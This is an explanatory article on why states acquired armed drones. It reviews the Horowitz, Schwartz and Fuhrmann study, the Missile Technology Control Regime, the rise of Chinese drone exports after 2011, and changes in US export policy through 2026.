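# Why states acquire armed drones: the study by Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann

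## What is an armed drone, and what limited its spread before 2011?

An armed drone is an aircraft with no one on board that releases weapons at a target. Military writers call it an uninhabited aerial vehicle, or UAV. In debates about which countries have armed drones, the term mainly means large, reusable machines such as the American Reaper, the Chinese Wing Loong and the Turkish TB2. These medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones cruise at roughly 3,000 to 9,000 metres, stay up for a day or so, fire missiles or drop guided bombs, and fly home.

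Political scientists call the spread of a weapon to new states proliferation. *Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022), by Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann, examines which states pursued armed drones and which obtained them between 1994 and 2019. One finding is that non-democracies became more likely than democracies to do so only from 2011. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (2022), by the same three scholars, links armed drone programmes in eighteen countries to significant reductions in terrorism. Horowitz earlier wrote *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), on why military innovations spread and with what consequences, and Fuhrmann wrote *Atomic Assistance* (2012), which argued that peaceful nuclear aid causes nuclear insecurity. Schwartz studies the spread of military technology, public opinion on the use of force, and when force works,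 according to a Carnegie Mellon University profile.

### Between a missile and an aircraft

The Predator, the Reaper's predecessor, began as an unarmed surveillance drone. The US Air Force sent a squadron to Bosnia in 1995, where the drones located targets for fighter jets, tracked refugee flows and checked bomb damage, staying aloft for up to 24 hours. In October 2000 the United States began flying unarmed Predators over Afghanistan to look for Osama bin Laden. Richard Clarke, then the White House counterterrorism chief, pushed to arm them, because an armed Predator could strike bin Laden as soon as it found him. According to *Drone Proliferation* (Catalano Ewers, Fish and colleagues, 2017), the United States tested Predators with Hellfire missiles in early 2001, but technical problems delayed a deployment planned for 1 September. After the attacks of 11 September, the United States rushed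 to deploy the missiles, and the first armed drone strike took place that November.

Like a crewed aircraft, a Reaper can watch a target, launch a weapon and return to base, but no crew member dies if the enemy shoots it down. Drones of this generation fly low and slowly, which makes them fairly easy to shoot down. For this reason, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) concluded in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* that drones would rarely be "winning weapons" between states. They expected states to keep using them against terrorists and domestic opponents, who seldom have serious air defences.

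NATO's glossary, quoted in Missile Matters' *Missiles, Drones, and Missile-Drones?*, defines a missile as a munition that moves under its own power and follows a controlled path through the air. A Reaper does not fit this definition because it launches munitions but is not itself one. One-way attack drones do fit, whatever their makers call them, because they have a built-in warhead and explode on impact. Missile Matters argues that analysts should treat them as missiles. Many models, known as loitering munitions, circle over an area until an operator or an onboard sensor picks a target. According to Gettinger (2023), in *One way attack*, the first to succeed commercially was Israel's radar-hunting Harpy of the late 1980s. Whether one-way drones are classed as missiles or drones affects any count of armed-drone states, because they come in far cheaper and smaller forms than a Reaper, and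 many more countries now make them.

### The Missile Technology Control Regime

Governments linked drones with missiles in law and policy long before the Predator flew. In 1987 the G7 governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and in 1992 its members extended this aim to chemical and biological weapons. The MTCR now has 35 members, which apply a shared export policy to a shared two-part list of equipment.

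Category I, the more restricted, covers complete rockets and UAVs that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems. The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* set "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these items (most writers call it a "strong presumption of denial"). A government may approve such an export only on rare occasions, after the buyer's government has given binding assurances about use, and the exporting government then takes on responsibility for seeing that the buyer keeps to them. The guidelines rule out the sale of Category I production facilities. Category II includes UAVs that reach 300 km with a smaller payload, and a long list of components. Members have more latitude over these sales and judge them case by case.

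The regime's founders put drones on a missile list because they worried that someone would load one with a weapon of mass destruction and use it as a cruise missile. In the 1980s, as Horowitz (2017) explained in an article for the regime's thirtieth anniversary, most drones were either targets that flew one way to test the accuracy of missiles or surveillance craft with very short range. The founders did not have in mind an aircraft that circles for a day and lands again. The guidelines explicitly exempt "manned aircraft", so when the Predator and Reaper arrived, they fell under much stricter rules than manned aircraft that did similar work. Horowitz complained that the United States could sell a NATO ally an F-35 fighter more easily than an unarmed Reaper.

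The threshold is also poorly suited to controlling armed drones, because it depends on how much a drone can lift and how far it can fly, not on whether it carries weapons. The Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, is therefore in Category I even though it is unarmed, while a lighter drone that carries missiles can fall outside that category.

Before he co-wrote the proliferation study, Horowitz already wanted members to exempt drones as they exempt crewed aircraft. He was also a co-author of the report by Catalano Ewers and colleagues, which urged Washington to loosen its export rules. He addressed the objection that even an arbitrary barrier is worth having if it keeps armed drones from governments that would use them for targeted killing or repression, and answered that the barrier had stopped working because buyers had other sellers. American policy has since moved some way toward his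 position. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* notes that since September 2025 the State Department has reviewed certain drone exports as it would fighter aircraft.

The other sellers exist because the regime is voluntary and incomplete. It is not a treaty, it has no means of verification, and its guidelines leave each decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government. Members promise to consult one another before selling something that another member has refused to sell. China and Israel, two of the leading drone exporters, are not members, though both say they follow the guidelines. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* reports that China's application to join remains under review because of concerns that China does not implement the guidelines effectively.

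A promise to follow the guidelines barely constrains an exporter that can design its drones to stay below the 500 kg payload threshold. According to Horowitz, the Chinese CH-3, Wing Loong and CH-4B all had announced payloads just under 500 kg, and the Israeli firm IAI gave 450 kg for the export version of its Heron TP, whose domestic version is a Category I system. Horowitz saw no military significance in the 50 kg difference. States declare these figures themselves, and no one can check them.

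Few states had armed drones before 2011. In a Good Authority article on the American export policy of 2018, Horowitz and Schwartz put the number of owners at about 20. At least twelve of those had acquired their drones since 2010, eleven from China and one, India, from Israel, which leaves about eight at most from the earlier period. Catalano Ewers and colleagues counted 439 drones transferred between countries from 2010 to 2014, of which 11 were armed. The United States, the most experienced maker, had delivered armed drones to only one foreign customer, the United Kingdom, by mid-2017. Effective controls under the MTCR would explain these low numbers, but a shortage of suppliers with good armed drones to sell, or a lack of demand from governments, would explain them equally well.

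### Wanting a weapon and being able to get it

Horowitz and Schwartz answered "Supply and demand" when asked how armed drones spread despite American restrictions. Most explanations of why weapons spread focus on either supply or demand.

The most obvious reason to want armed drones is a security threat. A government with a disputed border wants to watch it, and one fighting insurgents in a remote area wants an aircraft that can wait overhead until they appear. A state that wants more prestige than others grant it may also want drones because leading powers have them, regardless of how it would use them. The abstract of a handbook chapter, *Drone Proliferation in the Twenty-first Century*, lists emulation among the possible reasons to acquire drones, along with operational need, available technology and regime type (how democratic or autocratic a government is).

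Both democracies and autocracies could have reasons to want armed drones. Elected leaders suffer politically when pilots die, and a drone removes the pilot. Many autocrats distrust their own armed forces, and a drone gives them more central control over the use of force, as Fuhrmann told CISAC in *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*. *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2016) extends this argument to repression, which has often failed because large numbers of soldiers would not fire on fellow citizens. A drone crew is small and can sit in one place, where people loyal to the regime can supervise it. The reasoning is sound enough, but the article's evidence for it is thin. It cites research showing that autocrats are especially likely to seek armed drones, and a prediction by Robert Work, then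 US deputy secretary of defense, that authoritarian regimes would gravitate toward automated weapons. Neither shows that fear of disloyal troops led any particular autocrat to seek armed drones.

However insecure or ambitious a state is, it can acquire armed drones only if it has the industry to build them or if someone will sell them to it.

Export controls act only on supply, so it matters whether limited supply or limited demand kept the number of states with armed drones low before 2011. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann separated pursuit from acquisition, which helps show the difference. A state that seeks armed drones for years and fails to get them has demand without supply. The separation is imperfect because a government may not start looking until it hears that someone is selling.

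### What the earlier research had found

*Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017) introduced the first systematic data set on the spread of armed and unarmed drones, and found that both a state's interests and its capacity helped explain whether it acquired them. Countries with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to seek drones, but regime type also mattered. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed programmes than mixed regimes, which combine features of the two. A state's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it would obtain the most sophisticated drones.

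In this account, democracies and autocracies were both more likely to acquire drones than the regimes in between, and the two authors suggested that each had its own incentives. Those incentives could explain demand, but not why autocracies would overtake democracies at a particular date. If supply depended mainly on a country's own technology, the richer and more industrial states should have stayed ahead.

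Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli gave more weight to capacity and were more sceptical about how far drones would spread. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they disputed the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily in a globalised economy. They argued that to make an advanced weapon, a country needs laboratories, test ranges, factories and engineers with experience that it cannot easily borrow from other industries. To use the weapon, it also needs the organisation and infrastructure to support it. They tested both claims on loitering munitions, surveillance drones and uncrewed combat aircraft, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them.

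*Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (2016) puts the ground staff for a single high-end drone, such as a Reaper, at 300 to 600 skilled people. A military communications satellite programme costs billions of dollars, and most countries have no such satellites. Without them, the Gillis wrote in *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016), an operator cannot fly a drone much beyond 100 km. Learning to use drones well also took time. Iraq's first drone strike killed Iraqi soldiers. Israel had flown drones since the 1970s but, in the Gillis' judgement, worked out how to exploit them fully only after its poor performance against Hezbollah in 2006.

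The Gillis' evidence on manufacturing has held up less well. France spent about fifteen years on failed programmes before it bought Reapers in 2013. But they also cited Turkey, which in their view had not yet built its own equivalent of the Predator by May 2016 and was trying to buy Reapers. Thirteen months later, Horowitz listed Turkey among six countries that had built their own armed drones, and the Turkish TB2 is now one of the standard examples of an armed drone.

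The disagreement is partly about what counts as spread. The Gillis define drone warfare as the systematic use of drones to affect the outcome of battles, which excludes a handful of strikes on fixed targets by a government inside its own borders. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann considered use at home among the most consequential things a drone could do. A government that wants to hit rebels within 100 km of a ground station, where nobody can shoot back, needs far less than the American network of satellites and analysts. If a foreign supplier will sell it finished aircraft, it doesn't need a drone industry either, though it still has to find and train crews.

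## Which states pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019?

Only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had armed drones before 2011, and 18 more countries obtained them from 2011 to 2019, according to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020), Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann's summary of their research in Foreign Affairs. Three early owners is well below the maximum of about eight that the 2018 figures from Horowitz and Schwartz allowed. In *Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022), the three scholars tested whether security threats, regime type and the desire for status help explain which states wanted armed drones and which got them. This account of the study is based on its abstract and the scholars' public summaries.

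### Following countries over time

The study uses time-series data that follow the same countries from 1994 to 2019. Such data usually have one entry per country per year. Each entry records whether the country was seeking armed drones, whether it had them, and circumstances such as how much terrorism it suffered and how democratic it was.

Yearly data lets a researcher compare how well regime type predicts acquisition in earlier and later periods. In 2010 only three states had armed drones, all of them democracies, so a researcher who looked only at that year might conclude that democracies are especially keen on them. By 2019 the list was longer and included many non-democracies, but data from that year alone would not show when they had joined. Yearly data also helps to separate cause from effect, because if terrorism rises before a government starts looking for drones, the drones did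 not cause the rise.

The study has two outcomes, pursuing armed drones and obtaining them, and years can pass between the two. Drone Wars' *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), a country-by-country list from a British monitoring group, has several examples. The United States approved the sale of armed Reapers to Italy in 2015, but budget problems and political opposition delayed the purchase, and Italy's armed Reapers became operational only in late 2023. Indonesia worked on its own armed drone for at least seven years before cancelling the project in 2022. A researcher who recorded only ownership up to 2019 would miss both efforts. Italy's case also shows that a state can seek drones for years without getting them even when it has a willing supplier.

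### Security threats

Horowitz and colleagues found that security threats such as terrorism help drive the spread of armed drones but are not the only cause.

In *Do armed drones reduce terrorism?*, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) explain why a government facing terrorism might want armed drones. Militants who fear a strike move and communicate less, close their training camps and become more suspicious of recruits. Strikes can also kill members who are hard to replace, such as bomb-makers and forgers. Schwartz and Fuhrmann estimated that obtaining armed drones led to about six fewer terrorist attacks and 31 fewer deaths a year, reductions of 35% and 75%, though they cautioned that the size of the effect depends on modelling choices. They expect these benefits to attract more buyers.

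The finding about threats makes that estimate harder to trust. If governments seek drones when terrorism is at its worst, attacks in some of those countries would have fallen afterwards even without drones. Schwartz and Fuhrmann adjusted for civil war, income, terrorism in neighbouring countries and several other factors, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it. The true effect matters less for explaining who acquired drones than what governments believed when they bought them.

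States may acquire the most weapons when the threat from their rivals is moderate. Horowitz and Schwartz (2025), in *To compete or strategically retreat?*, studied how states acquired the means to find and precisely hit distant targets, including cruise missiles, bombers, satellites and submarines, from 1980 to 2017. States whose rivals had moderate capabilities of this kind had more than twice the capabilities of states whose rivals had very low or very high ones. Horowitz and Schwartz argue that a state has good reason to compete with a moderately armed rival, but less reason to buy the same weapons when the rival is far ahead, because catching up is harder.

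That study did not treat armed drones as a separate item, and terrorists have no such arsenal to compete with, so the curve may not apply to counterterrorism. It could well apply to states that want armed drones to use against a neighbour, since a Reaper or a Wing Loong is of little use against a rival with strong air defences.

### Regime type

Democracies and autocracies both have reasons to want armed drones. Horowitz and colleagues found that regime type had no significant effect from 1994 to 2010, but that non-democracies were significantly more likely both to pursue and to obtain them from 2011 to 2019. The three scholars attribute this change to China's entry into the export market.

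A gap is statistically significant if one that large would seldom arise by chance when regime type makes no difference. When a result is not significant, there may be no gap, or there may be too few cases to detect one. Only three countries, all democracies, obtained armed drones in the earlier period, which is too few for any statistical method to show much. The early result is therefore weak evidence that regime type was irrelevant to who got armed drones before 2011, and democracies may even have had an advantage. The result for pursuit may rest on more cases, since some governments presumably sought armed drones in those years without getting any.

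A change from "not significant" in one period to "significant" in the next is also weaker evidence of a real shift than it sounds, because an effect of constant size can become significant when there are more cases. The raw counts do support a shift here, since none of the three early owners was a non-democracy and at least nine of the 18 newcomers were.

### Status

Horowitz and colleagues found that states seeking more international standing were more likely to pursue armed drones. In the abstract, they do not say whether these states were also more likely to obtain them. A difference would make sense, because a state that wants armed drones may not find a seller. Still, the omission is not evidence that status has no effect on who obtains drones.

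Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government bought a weapon for prestige. Drone Wars' *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) listed Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan as countries that seemed to have bought armed drones for prestige, because the group had no evidence that the aircraft were operational. Kazakhstan had owned two Wing Loongs since 2017.

But drones sit idle for other reasons too. Iraq received at least four Chinese CH-4s in early 2015 and was using them against Islamic State by that December. In 2019 a US military report suggested that only one still worked, because of crashes and maintenance problems. Judging by its fleet that year, Iraq might have seemed to have bought the drones for prestige. Kyrgyzstan is also a doubtful example of buying for prestige. According to Drone Wars, its president opened a base for the country's Turkish drones in September 2022,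 and violence broke out along the border the next day. The border conflict gave Kyrgyzstan an obvious military use for drones, even if it had other reasons for wanting them.

### What "eight times as likely" means

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann estimate that non-democracies were over eight times more likely than democracies to obtain armed drones from 2011 to 2019. The estimate appears in a Foreign Affairs article, available in full in Majalla as *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*.

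A ratio does not tell us how likely either group was to acquire them. Here is an invented example. Suppose that a democracy without armed drones has a 0.3% chance of acquiring them in any given year, and a non-democracy has a 2.4% chance, which is eight times as high. To find the chance that a country still has none after nine years, take its yearly chance of going without and raise it to the ninth power:

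- For a democracy, 0.997⁹ is about 0.973, so the chance of acquiring armed drones within nine years is about 2.7%.
- For a non-democracy, 0.976⁹ is about 0.804, so the chance is about 19.6%.

In this example, four out of five non-democracies would still have no armed drones at the end of the period. The yearly chances are made up but realistic in size. Nine years of records for some 190 countries cover about 1,700 country-years, and 18 acquisitions in that time is a rate of about 1% a year.

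Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann do not explain in the article how they arrived at the figure of eight. They may have compared the share of countries in each group that acquired drones, or used a statistical model that allows for other differences between countries. A simple comparison seems unlikely to produce a number that high. At least three of the newcomers were democracies (France, which bought from the United States, and two of China's customers), so at most 15 were non-democracies. If the world had equal numbers of democracies and non-democracies, the ratio between the two shares would be at most five. It could exceed eight only if there were more than 1.6 democracies for every non-democracy.

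DroneXL's *China is a major exporter of armed drones* (2020), a trade-press report from the same week, put the ratio at four. That figure could be another estimate from the study or an error. The authors' own article is the better source.

### Small numbers and differing totals

Even with 1,700 country-years, nearly all the information about who acquires armed drones comes from the few in which a country acquired them. One country can therefore make a large difference. If 15 non-democracies and three democracies acquired armed drones, again from groups of equal size, the ratio would be five. Reclassifying one of those non-democracies as a democracy would lower the ratio to 3.5, while reclassifying one of the democracies as a non-democracy would raise it to eight.

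The list of states that obtained armed drones depends on dates as well as classifications. France had flown unarmed Reapers since 2014. It finished its first test launch of a weapon in December 2019 and carried out its first strike two days later, in Mali. If the test had happened a month later, France, one of the few democracies among the newcomers, would have fallen outside the study's period.

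The authors' own totals also differ. Three early owners and 18 newcomers make 21 countries, but Schwartz and colleagues counted 18 owners in total in their 2022 study of terrorism. Schwartz and Fuhrmann described these as all the countries that acquired armed drones between 2001 and 2019, and said they used open sources to identify which countries had fielded them and when. The 18 must include the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, which leaves 15 newcomers.

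New information after 2020 doesn't explain the difference, because Schwartz (2020) listed the terrorism study, already subtitled "Evidence from 18 Countries", in the same CV as the Foreign Affairs article. There are two possible explanations, both guesses. The two publications may use different definitions, since a state can buy an armed drone without bringing it into service. Or the Foreign Affairs article may contain an error. The difference is exactly three, the number of early owners, so the article may give the total number of owners as the number of newcomers.

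Counts of armed drone owners depend heavily on definitions. Drone Wars, which counts MALE drones and excludes one-way attack drones, found eleven new owners between 2013 and 2018. By May 2022 it listed 26 owners but was unsure whether four of them had working aircraft. Jordan, for instance, acquired six CH-4Bs in 2016, was reportedly unhappy with them and put them up for sale. Secrecy also makes counting harder. Palestinians had been reporting Israeli drone strikes since 2004, but Israeli officials did not acknowledge them until July 2022.

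Schwartz and Fuhrmann found that 11 countries carried out a drone strike from 2001 to 2019. But *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) cites conflict data in which 16 states used drones in 2018 alone. The second figure must rest on a broader definition, probably one that includes small commercial drones with improvised weapons, which the article discusses at length.

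These disagreements involve only a few countries, probably too few to erase the lead of non-democracies after 2011 but enough to change the ratio considerably. In *Arms Technology Data*, Hariri and Wingender (2025) recorded year by year, up to 2023, which states had adopted each of 29 arms technologies, including armed drones. Researchers could now use these dates to check independently whether the break in 2011 holds.

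### Other findings on regime type

*Droning On*, an earlier paper by Fuhrmann and Horowitz, found that democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes. The 2022 study compares democracies with non-democracies, a group that would normally include autocracies and most mixed regimes, so its results do not necessarily contradict the earlier finding.

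Both findings can be true. If autocracies acquire armed drones often enough, non-democracies as a group will acquire them more often than democracies, even though the mixed regimes among them seldom do. The 2022 result therefore does not mean that each step away from democracy makes a state more likely to get armed drones. The two studies also cover different years. *Droning On* appeared in May 2017, so it could not include acquisitions from the next two and a half years.

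The other is a master's thesis from Sabancı University in Turkey, *An Analysis on Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles (UCAVs)* (Büyüksavaş, 2021). Büyüksavaş started from the theory that voters punish leaders for costly wars, and so expected democracies to have more armed drones. The thesis reports no statistically significant relationship with regime type, but "regime type" here means the kind of authoritarian regime, such as a military junta or one-man dictatorship, so the result doesn't show whether non-democracies as a group are ahead of democracies.

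Büyüksavaş reports some evidence that more democratic states trade more in armed drones if they also spend heavily on their armed forces. The evidence is weak, because the result appears when the thesis uses the trade figures that countries report about themselves but reverses when it uses their trading partners' figures. Büyüksavaş also estimates how military spending affects trade at different levels of democracy, so a positive result shows that states with higher military spending trade more, but doesn't show whether more democratic states do.

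The thesis also measures trade rather than acquisition. Its figures come from the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms, where governments voluntarily report how many weapons they import and export. Büyüksavaş added imports and exports together, so a country that sells many aircraft scores as high as one that buys many. The register's category combines armed drones with crewed combat aircraft, so sales of fighter jets count as well. Büyüksavaş acknowledges that a country that builds its own armed drones and sells none abroad does not show up in the figures.

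## Did Chinese exports and American restraint favour non-democracies?

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann attribute the lead that non-democracies took after 2011 to a supply shock, in which a new seller suddenly changed who could buy armed drones. In their account, some governments already wanted the aircraft, mostly because of security threats, but the United States, which made the best ones, turned down nearly every buyer. Then China, which was outside the MTCR, began exporting armed drones with few conditions on their use. Most of the governments that bought them were not democracies.

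In a 2020 article in Majalla, the three scholars counted 18 countries as new owners of armed drones from 2011 to 2019. Eleven of them bought from China, and nine of those 11 were non-democracies in the year they first acquired armed drones. The United States exported armed drones only to France in the same period. The scholars' other work suggests that 18 is the total number of owners, not the number of new ones. If so, China supplied 11 of 15 newcomers, a larger share. In 2017, Catalano Ewers and colleagues named ten of China's customers: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Iraq, Jordan, Egypt, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Turkmenistan and Myanmar.

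Without China's customers, seven of the 18 newcomers remain. They include the democracies France and probably India, which had bought from Israel by 2018, and the non-democracies Iran and China. Even if the other three were all non-democracies, non-democracies would outnumber democracies by five to two, compared with 14 to four when China's customers are included. But this rough comparison assumes that none of those customers would have built armed drones or found another seller.

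China offered its drones to democracies as well as autocracies. Justin Bronk, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said in the institute's *China Meets Growing Demand for Armed Drones in Middle East* (2019) that Chinese models were less capable than American ones but "available pretty much to any state that wants to buy". The argument that Chinese exports favoured non-democracies is therefore incomplete without a reason why few democracies bought them.

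Horowitz and colleagues point to the conditions the United States places on how buyers use its drones. It can cut off spare parts and ammunition to a buyer that breaks its rules, and at one point even France needed American permission to deploy armed Reapers. Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese general, said one of China's advantages was that it does not "make demands over other governments' status and internal policies". Governments that expect to violate such demands benefit most from their absence, which helps explain why autocracies liked the Chinese offer. It doesn't explain why democracies that couldn't get Reapers mostly declined that offer. Part of the reason may be that many of them are American allies, and Catalano Ewers and colleagues noted that Chinese drones make it harder for a partner's forces to work with American forces.

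### The buyers that Washington refused

The best evidence for the supply argument comes from governments that asked the United States for drones first. Horowitz and Schwartz wrote in Good Authority that the Obama administration denied requests from Jordan, the UAE and Iraq for armed or advanced unarmed drones, and that all three then bought armed drones from China. Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist, described the same sequence in the UAE in RUSI's *Pentagon is scrambling as China ‘sells the hell out of’ armed drones* (2019). Kimball (2020) reported in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* that Saudi Arabia, another Chinese customer, had also failed to get large American drones.

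In these cases the buyers wanted drones before they turned to China, so Chinese salesmanship did not create the demand. They changed supplier when the United States refused to sell to them, as the argument predicts.

The accounts disagree on how final the refusals were. The South China Morning Post's *China fills gap left by US in Middle East military drone market* reported that Iraq and the UAE had failed to complete deals for Predators, which could mean a refusal, a disagreement over terms or a buyer that lost patience.

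Four refusals also do not explain all of China's customers. The United States seems very unlikely to sell Reapers to Myanmar or Turkmenistan under any version of its rules. Chinese supply mattered a great deal for buyers like these, but American restraint probably made no difference.

On its own, American policy gave democracies an advantage, but Chinese exports removed it. By 2018 the United States had approved armed drone sales only to Britain, Italy and France. The four governments it is known to have refused were all in the Middle East, and three were monarchies.

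Showing that restraint also hurt democratic allies would require examples of democracies that asked for drones and did not get them, or that never asked because they expected a refusal. Such cases are plausible, since Catalano Ewers and colleagues reported that close allies with access to American fighter aircraft often met "steep hurdles" when they wanted drones. But the scholars' two public articles do not name a democracy that Washington refused, and Italy waited a long time for armed Reapers because of its own budget and politics.

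### What else changed around 2011

Chinese drones were also cheap, and a RUSI report summarised by CBS News found that China had won sales through lower prices as well as the absence of political conditions. A cheap seller is also a supply shock, but one that works through price rather than political conditions. If non-democracies are poorer on average, low prices would have helped them most even if China had imposed every American condition. Price is a poor explanation for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which can afford expensive weapons, but it may explain some of the others. Looser American rules can therefore win back customers that Washington refused, but they won't help the United States sell to countries that could never afford a Reaper.

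Demand may have grown at the same time, and faster among autocracies. The Arab uprisings, which began in December 2010, gave authoritarian governments a new reason to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on crowds. Iraq was at war with Islamic State when it received its Chinese drones, and Nigeria used armed drones against Boko Haram. Drone technology was also becoming cheaper and more widespread, which helped countries such as Iran and Turkey to build their own. The refused requests show that demand existed before each purchase, but they do not show that it had been steady for years, because they went to an administration that took office in 2009.

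The study's results are consistent with this explanation. If only supply had changed, non-democracies should have become more successful at obtaining armed drones without necessarily seeking them more often. Horowitz and colleagues found that after 2011 non-democracies both sought drones more often and were more successful at obtaining them. Autocratic demand may have risen independently, or governments may have begun to look for drones once they heard that China would sell. Comparing the years before and after 2011 cannot separate these possibilities, because the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time would be attributed to the new seller. Researchers can adjust for terrorism or income, but a ruler's distrust of his army is much harder to measure.

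Better evidence would come from states that were already seeking armed drones before China began selling them. If Chinese supply made the difference, the non-democracies in that group should have started acquiring them soon after the sales began, while democracies with similar needs kept waiting. There may be too few such states for a statistical test, but a list of cases would still help. American records of which states asked for armed drones, when they asked, and how Washington responded would show whether it turned away democracies too.

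Iraq received its CH-4s in 2015 and Jordan in 2016, several years after the study's dividing line of 2011. The supply argument would be stronger if acquisitions by non-democracies rose only after Chinese models became available to them than if the rise started earlier. Researchers could also look at a weapon whose sellers did not change, perhaps crewed attack aircraft. If autocracies bought more of those after 2011 as well, growing demand would be a better explanation than the supply of Chinese drones.

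### American policy from 2015 to 2026

In the State Department's *U.S. Export Policy for Military Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015), the Obama administration tried to allow some sales under strict conditions. The United States would consider each request for military drones individually. Buyers had to agree to follow international law, to use armed drones only where they had a lawful basis for force, and not to use them for unlawful surveillance or force against their own populations. Sensitive models could require a government-to-government sale, with monitoring afterwards. The policy kept the MTCR's strong presumption of denial for Category I drones. In October 2016 the United States followed it with a joint declaration on the export and use of armed drones, which more than 40 countries signed.

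The Trump administration loosened the rules in April 2018. Abramson (2018) explained in *New Policies Promote Arms, Drone Exports* that manufacturers could now negotiate sales of armed drones directly with foreign governments. Unarmed drones with laser designators, which mark a target for another weapon, also no longer had to go through the government-to-government process. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noted that enhanced monitoring of how buyers used their drones, previously mandatory, became optional. The White House promised that direct sales would "level the playing field". But the presumption of denial remained, and Horowitz and Schwartz expected the policy to disappoint companies that wanted to export Reapers freely.

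The United States also tried to change the MTCR. In March 2018 it proposed that members treat drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h as Category II, which would cover the Reaper but not cruise missiles. The change required consensus, which members did not reach in two years of meetings. In July 2020 the United States adopted the speed rule on its own.

Christopher Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, gave the official justification in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*. He argued that a presumption of denial is not a ban. Like the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial, it must be possible to overcome, and the United States had decided to treat it as overcome for slow drones. The analogy is imperfect because the United States had made that decision in advance for a whole class of aircraft, rather than case by case as a court does, under guidelines that permit such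 exports only on rare occasions. Ford answered part of this objection by stressing that officials would still examine every sale, with no presumption of approval, and that the United States would still refuse to transfer production facilities.

By the time the three scholars published their article later that year, the administration had notified Congress of armed drone sales to Taiwan and the UAE. Yet Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) still described the UAE as having struggled to buy American drones. Tom Karako, who directs missile defence research at CSIS, another Washington think tank, blames how the State Department carried out the 2020 change. Its nonproliferation offices wrote the detailed guidance, and he says the new process added delays and conditions.

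In January 2025 the Biden administration gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports, including missiles as well as drones, to certain partners, but kept the presumption of denial. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further, but only for drones, announcing that it would review them much as it reviews crewed fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu (2025) reports in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* that an unnamed American official told Reuters the aim was to become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China".

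Officials reviewing a drone as a fighter aircraft must still weigh human rights, compliance with the laws of war and the risk that the weapon ends up with someone else, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. Department of State Eases Military Drone Export Review Policy* (2025). The announcement did not change the list of controlled weapons, and it left unclear which models qualify and what happens to loitering munitions. The largest prospective sale was to Saudi Arabia, which had requested more than 100 Reapers in the spring of 2025 but had not completed a purchase.

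The Commerce Department issued two more rules in 2026, but neither does much to ease exports of armed drones the size of the Reaper. The January rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), covers civil drones. Under it, companies need no licence to export models with less than an hour's endurance to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, another export control group. It also eases exports of longer-range cargo and crop-spraying drones to close allies, unless the drones can carry 500 kg over 300 km. The department expected the rule to reduce licence applications by 30 a year.

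The final rule of 13 August raised the endurance limit to three hours. DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026) explains that the rule also made it easier to export some military drones to close allies, but only those not on the State Department's munitions list.

The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), issued in August, says that further reforms to how the United States applies the MTCR "may be appropriate" so that close allies can contribute more to common defence, but it does not specify any.

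### Should the United States sell more armed drones?

In their 2020 article, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann concluded that American restraint had failed to stop the spread of armed drones, put democratic allies at a disadvantage, and let China build defence relationships with American partners. They offered the incoming Biden administration three choices: bring back the Obama-era restrictions and cede the market to China, accept that it could not return to them, or take a middle path of closer scrutiny than under Trump but easier access for close allies, especially democracies. They expected American sales to narrow the lead of non-democracies and speed up the spread of armed drones overall.

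Restraint can slow a weapon's spread even if it doesn't stop it. The buyers the United States refused got less capable aircraft than they had wanted. Iraq struggled to keep its CH-4s flying, and Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale. Whether these effects justified the loss of American influence is a matter of judgement.

The prediction about democracies also depends on who the new customers are. Taiwan is a democracy, but the UAE and Saudi Arabia are not. Those two already own Chinese armed drones, so selling them Reapers would give them better aircraft but would not increase the number of countries with armed drones.

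Rachel Stohl, an arms trade specialist at the Stimson Center, opposed both of the first Trump administration's changes. In 2018 she objected that they stressed the benefits of arms exports and neglected the long-term risks. In 2020 she argued that reinterpreting the MTCR would let other countries ignore its limits too. Ford, by contrast, argued that the regime would come under pressure, and might break, if members could not adapt its rules to new technology. Neither could prove the point in 2020, and lawyers writing in the National Law Review in 2025 still did not know how other members would respond. But a government that wants to export something in Category I can now cite the United States as a precedent for deciding for itself what the category means.

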